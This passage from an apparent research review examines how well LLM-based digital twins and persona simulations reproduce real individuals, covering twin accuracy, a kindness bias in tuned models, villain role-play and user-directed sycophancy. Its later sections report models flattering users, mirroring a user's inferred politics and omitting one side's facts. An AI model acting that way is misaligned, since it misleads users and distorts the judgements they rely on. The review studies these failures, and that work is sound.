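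The correlations in the mega-study are also much lower than those Park and colleagues first reported, but the two can't be compared. Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the humans' across people, one question at a time, whereas Park and colleagues correlated them across questions, one person at a time. Suppose people rate how much they value their families and how much they enjoy paperwork. Almost everyone rates the first high and the second low, and so would a twin built without any information about its person. That twin's answers would correlate strongly with almost anyone's across questions, but they wouldn't predict how people differ on either question.

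In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used six models to build twins from Twin-2K-500, then correlated the twins' answers with their originals' answers both across questions and across people. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would give. A company that advertises a twin's correlation with its original should therefore state which kind it means, because only a correlation across people shows that the twin reproduces how its original differs from other people.

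### Errors that bear on flattery

Digital twins were appealing partly because people hoped real personal data would correct an ordinary model's sycophancy and conventional answers. Peng and colleagues did not test for sycophancy, but several of their results suggest how far personal data can shift a model from its default behavior.

On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, the full twins' answers differed from those of the people they copied by 0.252 on average, but by only 0.175 from the answers the same model gave when it knew nothing about the person. The paper calls that uninformed model the "base LLM", but it is GPT-4.1, a tuned assistant, and not a base model in the sense used here. So when the twins fail to match their people, they shift toward the answers of a preference-tuned model, including any kindness that the tuning produced.

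The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. People's answers contain slips and reflect passing moods that no twin could reproduce, which adds to the distance between twin and person but not to the distance between two runs of a model. Even so, the twins were closer still, at 0.132, to versions given only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping. When the personal record changed a twin's answers, it moved them largely toward those of a typical member of the person's group. The same process would turn a simulation of one curt finance director into a generic finance director.

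Twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, significantly so for 140. This is partly what good forecasting would produce. A forecaster who knows little about someone minimises error by guessing near the average, and at a correlation of 0.2 the best guesses would vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. But it is a serious fault in a stand-in for an unusual person. Zhang and Ma found a matching pattern in the errors. The higher a person's own answer, the further the twin's answer tended to fall below it, and the reverse held for people who answered low. Any imperfect predictor would show some of this pattern, but whatever the cause, it makes the twin of a harsh judge too lenient.

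Peng and colleagues' analysis by topic is the most relevant to flattery. They classified the 164 outcomes and checked where twins tracked people best. Correlations were significantly lower on outcomes where social desirability was salient, meaning that one answer would make the respondent look better than another. They were also lower where people had to judge something as positive or negative, which is what users ask a simulated boss or critic to do. The paper has only what it calls descriptive evidence suggesting that the twins gave the more socially desirable answers, since low correlations alone don't show this. People also make themselves look better in surveys, so a twin that gives more desirable answers than they do is exaggerating a description that is already flattering.

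Where twins' opinions differed from people's, the twins were mostly more positive. They were more likely to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They were relatively more favourable to people who donate to both political parties, and they minded targeted advertising and algorithmic hiring less. The paper's news release, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes this pattern as greater optimism about human behaviour and technology. But when twins rated the creativity of ideas, they marked ideas down for having come from humans.

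Some of these findings are better supported than others. The accuracy and correlation figures come from the preregistered evaluation. The researchers also preregistered 31 broader comparisons between twins and people, including several of those on trust and technology, but they predicted no direction for them and identified the pattern afterwards from a selection of the results. The analyses of social desirability, closeness to the uninformed model and the other distortions were exploratory. The tilt toward trusting and socially approved answers is therefore a well-grounded hypothesis about twins. The finding that twins capture individual differences only weakly is firmer, because it also appears in the preregistered figures.

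Twins were less accurate for people with less education and income, and for people whose politics or religious attendance were far from moderate. They were also more rational and better informed than the people they copied. They tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with right answers, and they resisted several biases that people fall for.

Zhang and Ma saw this with other models. In a scenario about whether to vaccinate, about 45% of people typically refuse, because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. The twins refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time across five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures. Accepting the vaccine is both the reasoned answer and the socially approved one, so the result doesn't show whether the twins were too rational or too virtuous.

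Excess rationality could even make a simulation less agreeable than its original. A director who has spent three years on a failing project may welcome a proposal to continue it, while the twin recommends closing it. The twin's excess agreement would then be negative, and an employee who rehearsed with it would prepare for objections the director would never raise.

### A good average and a poor likeness

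A group of twins can reproduce the average behaviour of a group of people even if no twin resembles the person it copies. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) based a test on this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They call twins statistically substitutable if adding their answers lets a researcher survey fewer people and still estimate a human quantity as precisely and without bias.

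Wang and colleagues applied the test to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each of which showed people one of two versions of a question. In the framing experiment, which changed the wording of a choice but not its substance, answers to the two versions differed by 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins. The twins did well by that measure. They then subtracted the average for each version to see whether people who gave unusually high answers had twins that did too. The remaining correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003.

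The median over the 12 experiments was 0.028. How little that is worth follows from a condition in the theory. If a study needs $N$ human answers and has collected only $n$, twins can make up the shortfall only when this remaining correlation $\rho$ satisfies

$$\rho^2 > 1 - \frac{n}{N}$$

When a study has 90% of its human answers, digital twins can stand in for the rest only if their correlation is above 0.316. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.260, and in that experiment the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues repeatedly hid a tenth of the human answers, and the twins' answers were never able to replace them.

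An accurate average can hide flattery in individual twins. If the twins of harsh people are two points too kind and the twins of warm people are two points too cold, the errors can cancel and leave the average exactly right. That might be acceptable to a market researcher, but not to an employee practising on a simulation of one particular boss, because no other twin's error offsets that one.

### Whether newer models change the picture

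Peng and colleagues tested other models, including GPT-5, several DeepSeek and Gemini models, and a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on the Twin-2K-500 data. None performed better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

Wang and colleagues compared older and newer models on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where a person's party should help the prediction. The correlation that remained after removing group averages rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4. It also rose from 0.017 to 0.111 between two Llama models, but fell from 0.195 to 0.187 between two Qwen models. Zhang and Ma found that models differed widely in which human biases they reproduced. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16, and Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced 5.

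The strongest case for progress is the rerun by Park and colleagues, which repeats several of the mega-study's tests on Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given only demographic facts behaved as Peng and colleagues had described. They gave the same answer as a model told nothing about the person 75% of the time, and the same answer as the person only 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers matched the uninformed model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. People matched their own answers 80% of the time.

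The richer record also roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured across the whole group, but it eliminated none of them. The average error in the mean answer fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. The twins had almost no political lean on questions related to ideology, though that is little evidence of whether they were too trusting.

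A better model is only one possible reason for the improvement. Another is that Park and colleagues tested twins on questions close to what the twins had been told, while the mega-study tested them on new situations. The survey-based twins had been given the person's answers to the rest of the same survey. For the interview-based twins, the answer was stated in the interview for about one question in ten and could be inferred for about four more in ten. Testing the interview-based twins on the mega-study's questions would separate the two explanations, but the interviews are not public. Park and colleagues disclose that they have financial interests in simulation companies and that their original preregistration included neither the combined twins nor the distortion measures.

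Park and colleagues also had participants play games for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. In these games, the most profitable choice is usually the selfish one. The twins leaned further toward the most profitable choices than people did, and the interviews didn't help. When the researchers instead trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers, its survey accuracy rose to 75.2%, but it contributed too much in the games. A twin can therefore be too selfish or too generous, depending on how its makers built it and whether the question concerns values or money.

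The kind of information seems to matter more than the amount. Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random and lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and Ma predicted personality answers almost as well from the few related questions as from the whole record. If that holds for criticism and praise, a simulated boss built from examples of how the real one has responded to other people's proposals should be more accurate than one built from a long personality questionnaire.

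A personality test won't settle whether a twin is as disagreeable as the person it copies. Zhang and Ma tested such measures for metric invariance, which means that each question is as closely tied to its trait in twins as in people, and found that it did not hold in any comparison. A twin and a person with the same agreeableness score may have given different answers, so equal scores are weak evidence that they are equally ready to say no.

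### Without a user in the room

These surveys give the twin no one to please, so they can measure general kindness but not whether a twin sides with its user. A twin that overstates its trust in strangers might still defend that trust against a cynical user, and a twin that matched its person on every survey question might give in at the first objection. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments that expose twins to someone else's opinion.

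The twins also answer before any conversation begins, so an error in their answers is a starting bias, not drift. But comparisons between models do show the drift that a change of model can cause. Park and colleagues found that when the models had only demographic facts, GPT-4o hardly reduced the variety of people's answers, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reduced it markedly. Upgrading such a simulation from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 would have made its characters more alike.

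A test for drift through use would be simple to add to the design. Researchers could give a twin the same questionnaire before and after a month of conversations with a user, and give it to the person the twin copies both times, since people change their minds too.

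## Experiments on whether tuned models can play disagreeable people

Digital twins tend toward the tuned model's default answers. This could ruin a simulation of a ruthless person if tuning has made ruthless answers hard for the model to produce at all. Researchers have looked for this problem by having tuned models play antisocial survey respondents and fictional villains, and by comparing tuned models with their base versions.

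### How far survey answers lean toward kindness

The benevolence-bias study by Li and colleagues, published in August 2026, uses 406 questions from the American National Election Studies, the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and a cross-cultural replication of experiments on risky choices. Each question's answer options run from least to most benevolent. Li and colleagues sampled real respondents, gave a model demographic facts about each one, and had the model answer in that person's place.

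They scored the answers in two ways. The Benevolence Tendency Bias compares the model's answers to a question with people's answers:

$$\text{BTB} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{i}{N}\,(F_i - G_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of options, $F_i$ is the share of the model's answers on option $i$, and $G_i$ is the share of people's answers on that option. The score is the difference between the model's average answer and people's average answer, measured in options and divided by $N$. On a four-option question, a score of 0.06 means that the model's average answer is about a quarter of an option kinder, as if one in four simulated respondents had chosen the next kinder option.

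The Benevolence Win Rate compares each simulated answer with the real respondent's. The model scores 1 if its answer is kinder, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if its answer is harsher, so an average of 0.5 means its answers are kinder as often as they are harsher.

The average shift was 0.059 on social desirability and 0.066 on harm aversion, with win rates of 0.565 and 0.569. On emotional softening it was 0.001. Li and colleagues' text counts 18 models, but their results list 23. Averages calculated over all 23 are almost the same:

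| Category | What the kinder answer expresses | Average shift | Models that leaned kinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aversion | Reluctance to cause or accept harm | 0.068 | 22 of 23 |
| Social desirability | A respectable picture of oneself | 0.062 | 23 of 23 |
| Fairness optimism | Belief that people and outcomes are fair | 0.012 | 17 of 23 |
| Prosociality | Willingness to help others | 0.011 | 17 of 23 |
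| Benevolent interpretation | A charitable view of others' motives | 0.005 | 14 of 23 |
| Emotional softening | Milder feelings | 0.004 | 10 of 23 |

The bias is small but consistent in two categories and close to zero in the rest. Emotional softening, which seems closest to a critic holding back criticism, shows no clear bias. But multiple-choice answers can't include the apologies and compliments that soften a written verdict, and Li and colleagues say that free-form answers need a separate study.

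Within the Qwen3 family, the bias grew as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Across families, more capable models were slightly less biased, though capability explained only 16% of the variation. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the bias in all three models tested but did not eliminate it in any of them.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes to find out where the bias comes from. Both versions at each size share the same original training, so any difference must come from what the developer did afterwards. Tuning made the answers kinder at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with the largest increase at 32 billion, but very slightly less kind at 3 billion.

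This is the study's best causal evidence, but it comes from one model family. If tuning raised or lowered the score at random, the score would rise for at least four of five model sizes 19% of the time. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the earlier training on example answers.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, isolated the effect of preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and StackExchange, either counting every answer equally or giving popular answers more weight. Giving popular answers more weight made the models worse at predicting answers that other people had written, even though humans had written all the training text.

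The models also got worse when Yuan and colleagues gave unpopular answers more weight, and when they shuffled the same weights at random. So the decline doesn't depend on what voters like. If a model already answers as people do, favouring any answers over others makes it less like them. Tuning can therefore narrow a model's range without making it kinder, and any added kindness must come from the raters' particular tastes.

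Larger comparisons support the narrowing, though much of what they measured has little to do with kindness. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict individual responses in hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models beat their tuned versions in almost every pairing. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but it widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest on reasoning and language tasks, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is a word. Adding a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores changed the predictions by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

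Tuning sometimes makes models better at predicting people's answers. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had models predict how groups of people answer questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than spreading the guesses evenly over the options. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agrees. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and it became a loss on the most divisive questions. The method may explain part of this pattern, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages.

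Getting better at questions where most people agree does little to help a model simulate someone who rejects the consensus. In SimBench, even the best models often did worse than assuming every answer was equally likely, both on a test of Machiavellianism (the readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends) and on questions about conspiracy theories.

The comparison of base and tuned models that comes closest to dealing with a difficult person uses games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of models on 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing a repeated game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Base models predicted the decisions better than their tuned counterparts in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

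In the first round of bargaining, however, the tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Once two players have a history, people retaliate, hold out and return favours, and the tuned models predicted this less well. They did better on one-shot games and lotteries, where people's choices stay closer to the textbook answer. Base models still won 100 of 106 comparisons when the models were told to take a selfish role. The scores are correlations, so they don't show whether the tuned models erred toward cooperation. Still, someone rehearsing a second round of negotiation has reason to distrust a simulated opponent.

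Two further studies fit this pattern but don't establish its cause. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) found that untuned versions of three small models wrote more convincing social media posts than the tuned versions, and that emotional tone remained the clearest sign that a machine had written a post. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33.2% of real ones. According to the paper, its design can't show whether tuning causes such shifts.

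### Asking for someone worse than average

Simulations that are kinder on average would be a minor problem if users could get a harsh character by asking for one. Li and colleagues tested whether they could by rewriting their respondents' descriptions to include antisocial, self-interested and harm-tolerant attitudes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini then answered the same questions.

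The new descriptions made the answers less kind on fairness optimism, emotional softening and benevolent interpretation. On social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion, they sometimes raised the scores slightly and never brought them below the average for ordinary people, even when the model was told to play someone callous.

Li and colleagues conclude that tuned models have lost some ability to imitate such people. But the models' respectable answers on social desirability could be accurate imitation, since a manipulative person may well claim to be honest and considerate in a survey. This explanation works less well for harm aversion and prosociality, where many questions concern what someone would do or accept. Li and colleagues also didn't run the test on base models, so the results show a limit in three tuned models but don't show that tuning caused it.

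Other tuned models overshoot when told to be disagreeable. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models descriptions of 1,144 invented people, including whether each was low, neutral or high on five personality traits, and had the models complete a standard personality test. Real groups of people usually differ on such traits by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, and psychologists would call a difference of 2 huge. Qwen3-32B's high and low characters differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Every model that followed the descriptions closely produced a difference above 6.

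The two results are compatible if the kind of question matters. On a personality test, a model told to play a rude character only has to repeat its instructions. To answer a question about harm or generosity, it has to work out what a rude or callous person would do. In Xiao and colleagues' moral dilemmas, the characters' political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers, even though the models had followed instructions about personality closely. Similarly, a simulated boss might describe himself as impossible to please but still approve a budget.

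Extra training on role-play did not reliably help. CoSER-Llama-8B, trained on characters from literature, chose the middle option for 83.7% of the personality questions. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their results concern the effect of further training on models that were already tuned.

### Speaking as a person or predicting the person

Li and colleagues had the same three models answer as themselves, play a person ("You are this person; answer the question"), and predict a person's answer ("Which answer would this person choose?"). Answers were kindest when the models spoke for themselves, less kind when they played a person, and least kind when they predicted a person's answer. Even the predictions were kinder than people's real answers.

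Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) add base models to this comparison in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 questions on economic issues from a Pew survey. To test speaking, they had each model answer every question 100 times as a participant, in its own words, and a second model matched the replies to the survey's options. To test prediction, they asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average error, measured as how many options the answers would have to move to match the human distribution.

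| Model | Speaking, base | Speaking, tuned | Predicting, base | Predicting, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Tuning made every model worse at speaking as people but left it as good or better at predicting them. The larger Olmo model was nearly twice as accurate when predicting people as when speaking as them. A tuned model can evidently predict how people differ and still fail to reproduce those differences when it speaks as them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on prediction, had the lowest error of all, at 0.267.

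When the tuned models spoke as members of different groups, such as Democrats or very conservative people, they also exaggerated the differences between the groups to about twice their real size. Base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model may always be an assistant imitating someone else, though they note that a simple loss of randomness could also explain the result.

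This suggests simulating a real person in two steps. The software could first ask the model whether the finance director would approve the Lisbon office, then have it write a reply in his voice that keeps to that decision. None of these studies tested such a design, and predicting one director is harder than predicting a group's percentages. But it would at least separate predicting his decision from writing the reply, where much of the distortion seems to arise.

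### Contrastive calibration

Li and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the model unchanged. The software asks each question twice, once with the description of the person and once with only "You are a survey respondent." The second set of probabilities shows which answers the model favours when it has nobody in particular to play. The software then divides that preference out:

$$P^*(a) \propto \frac{P(a \mid \text{persona})}{P(a \mid \text{neutral})^{\alpha}}$$

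The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the correction removes the whole of the neutral preference.

Suppose a model simulating a notorious miser is asked whether he would tell a shopkeeper who had given him too much change. With the miser's description, the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Without it, the probability is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. At half strength, the software divides 4 by the square root of 9, which gives odds of 1.33 to 1, or 57%. At full strength, it divides 4 by 9, which gives 31%. If 55% of real misers would tell the shopkeeper, the half-strength estimate is nearly right and the full-strength estimate is far too low.

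Li and colleagues saw the same overshoot in practice. With Qwen3-32B, a strength of about 0.5 brought all six categories close to the human average, while full strength pushed several below it. This is likely because the neutral answer is partly correct. Most people probably would speak up about the change, so removing the model's whole preference also removes the part that people share.

The correction worked better than the alternatives tested. Raising or lowering the randomness of the answers barely changed the bias, and translating the questions into Chinese never reversed its direction. Asking a model whether its answer reflected the person's background or its own preference led it to retract some of its kindest answers, but its average stayed above the human average.

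All these results are averages over many simulated people, which can hide errors in individual ones. If a simulated generous person answers yes 95% of the time, the method at half strength lowers that to 86%, even if 95% was right. As with the penalty for agreement, a developer would need the real person's answers to choose the right strength. The method also needs a short list of possible answers with a probability for each, so it can be used on survey questions but not on replies in a conversation.

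### Villains from fiction

Answering a survey involves little acting. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 model configurations act out scenes with characters from novels. They sorted the characters into four moral levels and chose 200 from each. Each model received a character profile, a scene and instructions to perform as an expert actor.

A language model then judged how well the performance fitted the character. It gave each inconsistency between 1 and 5 penalty points, and a formula turned these into a score:

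$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

$D$ is the total number of penalty points, $D_m$ is the largest single penalty and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. If a villain speaks six times and receives penalties of 3 and 1, the score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

| Moral level | Example or description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
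| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning people with faults or dubious methods | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | People who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Scores drop most between flawed but good characters and egoists. This drop matters more for simulations of real people than the low score for villains, because users are much more likely to rehearse a conversation with a self-interested manager than with a sadistic king. The drop persisted whether or not the models reasoned first, and whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character.

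GLM-4.6 scored highest at playing villains, with 2.96, and Qwen3-Max scored lowest, with 2.33. Skill at ordinary chat was a poor predictor of skill at playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first in a popular chatbot ranking but came fourteenth out of 18 as a villain. Yi and colleagues attribute such results to strong safety training, but they didn't measure how much each model had received. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower on villains than on paragons, and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.72 lower.

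A low score for playing a villain doesn't necessarily mean that a model was too nice. Some low scores could come from refusals, since a model that declines to play a murderer has broken character. The instruction to act was meant to prevent refusals, but Yi and colleagues don't report how many occurred. A model can also score low by making characters too openly hostile. In a scene between Maeve and Erawan, two scheming rulers from a fantasy series, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits into a shouting match with threats and shoving, and the judge penalised it for crude acting.

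The results for individual traits also suggest that poor acting is part of the problem. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones, and among villains the penalties for "hypocritical", "deceitful" and "selfish" were especially high, at 3.52 to 3.55. But the penalty was higher for "loyal" villains (3.74) than for "cruel" ones (3.33). If safety training were the only cause, the models should have played loyal villains better than cruel ones.

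Bias in the judge is harder to rule out as an explanation. Yi and colleagues report no check of its penalties against human readers, and a tuned judge might misread a convincing villain. The scoring formula also favours talkative performances, because four extra turns of dialogue offset a one-point penalty. Villains had slightly more listed traits to get wrong, about 6.8 each compared with 6.2 for paragons, but this can't explain the drop for egoists, who had the fewest, at 6.0. A stronger test would have human readers score the same scenes as played by base models, tuned models and amateur actors. The study shows that tuned models play selfish characters worse than good ones, but without such a test we can't tell how much of the gap comes from tuning.

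Like the surveys, these scenes contain no user to side with, unlike the tests in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, which measured sycophancy in 275 invented characters. Even so, a hostile character could give in. In the shouting match, the judge also penalised Claude's Maeve for too readily revealing a key's location between insults.

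## Experiments in which the user takes a side

Researchers test for flattery itself by having a user state an opinion, reveal who they are or object to an answer, and then measuring whether the model's answers shift toward that user's apparent views. Most of these experiments use assistants or invented characters, so they show how easily a model in a role yields to the user, but not whether a real person would have yielded as much.

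### Agreeing with users and mirroring their outlook

A simulated finance director could side with the analyst who wants a Lisbon office in two ways. He could tell her she is right, or he could give no verdict but describe the firm's position as she sees it, with a lot about growth and little about the cost of the lease. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, in which replies are overly agreeable or flattering, from perspective sycophancy, in which replies excessively mirror the user's viewpoint. A test that counts only approvals would miss perspective sycophancy.

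Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested separately how models respond to a user's identity and to a user's stated opinion. If a model is told who a user is but not what they think about the issue, it has no stated opinion to agree with, so any shift in its answer is toward the outlook it predicts for such a user. The researchers had 13 tuned models comment on 450 short news items about US policy, each with evidence for the left and for the right. Some prompts included the user's personal argument for one side, some described the user as one of nine types of voter from a Pew Research Center study, and some did both. Three judge models then scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

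All 13 models shifted toward the politics they associated with the user's voter type, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted toward a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to opinions tended to respond least to voter type (correlation −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's comments differed by 10.3 points between users who argued for the right and users who argued for the left, but by only 4.6 points between right-leaning and left-leaning voter types. Kimi K2.5's comments differed by 15.8 points between voter types, but moved 5.2 points away from a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 would therefore have appeared fairly independent in a test that used only stated opinions.

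Mirroring was also harder to spot. The judges found that comments left out one side's facts 9% of the time when the model was told nothing about the user, 20% when it was told what type of voter the user was, and 28% when the user had argued for a side. Mirroring doesn't always please the user, either. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning policy, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved about 7 points to the right. Similarly, a clone that has been told an employee works in sales might give her the answer a salesperson would be expected to want, even if she has just argued against it.

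The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They framed the task as providing an analysis for a user with the background described, which could reasonably be read as a request to tailor the comment.

### Whether a persona resists the user

Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a political persona of their own: a left-wing outsider, a disengaged centrist or a religious conservative. If playing a committed character makes a model less easily swayed by its user, the comments should have moved less, or moved differently between characters.

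The user's opinion had nearly the same effect on the comments whichever persona the model was playing. The persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in the comments' final position on the scale, but for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved them. The user's opinion accounted for 4.5% to 6.9% of the variation in final position, and the interaction between persona and opinion added no more than 0.6%. With o4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2, the description of the user affected the comments slightly more than the persona did.

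The persona therefore sets the starting point, and the user moves the model away from it about as far as before. If a user's argument moves comments 4 points to the left, a conservative character who starts at +6 ends at +2, and a centrist who starts at 0 ends at −4. The conservative character still sounds conservative, so a user who sees only the final comment would think the character's views had not changed.

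Simulations meant to copy people are flawed if they all shift their opinions by the same amount. If a simulated lifelong activist shifts as far as a simulation of someone who rarely thinks about politics, the simulations have captured the two people's opinions but not how stubbornly they hold them. A survey of opinions can't detect that the simulations distinguish individuals poorly in this way.

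These personas describe large groups of voters, and a more detailed description of one person might yield less to the user. The judges' scores are also rough, correlating with human ratings at 0.63 on 100 comments to users who had given both an opinion and an identity. The study measured only single replies, so it can't show whether the characters would have yielded more as the conversation went on.

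### Copying a disagreeable person

While the voter types differ mainly in their politics, the characters in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* differ in temperament, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each of 13 small models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, played all 275 characters and responded to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement, such as "Don't you agree?" Software searched each reply for keywords and scored it 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

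The researchers measured how agreeable each character was by having the model rate the character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. In 9 of the 13 models, characters with higher ratings agreed with users significantly more often. The table shows the two strongest of these results and three of the exceptions.

| Model | Agreement without a character | Average agreement in character | Correlation with agreeableness |
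|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 5% | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 59% | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 40% | −0.48 |

In the nine models tested, playing a character lowered average agreement below the usual rate. A tuned model's tendency to agree therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to every role, and describing a difficult temperament can make it disagree. The exception was the smallest model, which agreed with everything regardless of the character described.

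Some of these models are more likely to disagree too much than to agree too much. Llama's characters agreed only 5% of the time on average, even with the accommodating mediators included. If a real mediator would agree with half of what people tell her, a copy that almost never agrees is a poor likeness, even if it agrees more often than the copy of a critic. As with digital twins, the correlation can be high despite this error.

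The study doesn't measure a character's willingness to yield separately from his own opinion. A confrontational character may reject the user's view because he is hard to sway or because he already holds the opposite view, and the researchers didn't ask the characters for their opinions before the user spoke. The model playing the character also produced the agreeableness ratings. The correlation therefore shows that a model acts consistently with its own reading of a description, which may differ from how the person's colleagues would describe them.

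The paper also introduces a Trait-Truthfulness Gap, which compares a character with the assistant and not with a real person:

$$\text{TTG} = (S_{\text{character}} - S_{\text{base}})(1 + A)$$

Here $S_{\text{character}}$ and $S_{\text{base}}$ are the rates of agreement with and without the character, and $A$ is the character's agreeableness from 0 to 1. The paper places scores above 0.1 in a "deceptive zone". If a model agrees 36% of the time without a character and 50% of the time when playing one with an $A$ of 0.8, the score is 0.14 × 1.8, or 0.25, so the character counts as deceptive. But if the real person being simulated also agrees half the time, the simulation has no excess agreement.

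Together, the two studies suggest that a persona prompt should describe how a person responds to disagreement as well as what the person believes. Political descriptions barely changed how far users could shift a model's position, but descriptions of temperament were associated with large differences in agreement. No experiment has compared the two kinds of description in the same models with the same measure, so this recommendation is only a reasonable guess.

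### Standing by a claim under challenge

A user can also push back without offering any argument. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), using 15 historical roles, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, as well as generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. They made the model begin by asserting something the character would have believed but that is false today, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the character stood by the claim.

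They compared two ways of training a model to play a character. Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 questions with answers in the character's voice. Open Character Training started with a short document about the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit the document, and then trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

| Model and training | Stood by beliefs of the character's era |
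|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Open Character Training | 62% |
| Qwen 3 8B, fine-tuned | 17% |
| Qwen 3 8B, Open Character Training | 42% |

When asked who they were, the fine-tuned Llama's characters answered in character 98% of the time. But they often gave up a belief while staying in the role, so a simulated Darwin would still sound like Darwin after dropping one of his opinions. Persona prompts preserved these beliefs even less well than fine-tuning did.

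This is evidence that the role is fragile, but not clearly evidence of flattery. The user never states a view, and the model has been trained on modern science that contradicts the character's beliefs. If the model were simply giving in to the user, it should have withdrawn true claims as readily as false ones. The fine-tuned characters stood by 65% of the true claims that people of their era accepted, so much of the difference probably comes from the model's own knowledge. A living finance director's doubts about Lisbon don't conflict with established facts, so a simulation might defend them more often than a simulated Darwin defends the aether. Still, the characters gave up about a third of the true claims after one vague objection.

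After Open Character Training, the deeper form of training, Llama's characters also defended 13.5% of false claims that the real person would have rejected, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning. Some of the extra firmness was therefore stubbornness. Sturgeon and colleagues had no record of how the historical figures responded to such a challenge, so they couldn't say how firm each one should have been. A good simulation of Darwin, for example, shouldn't give way at the first mention that experts disagree, because he heard that for much of his life.

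### What the model knows about its user

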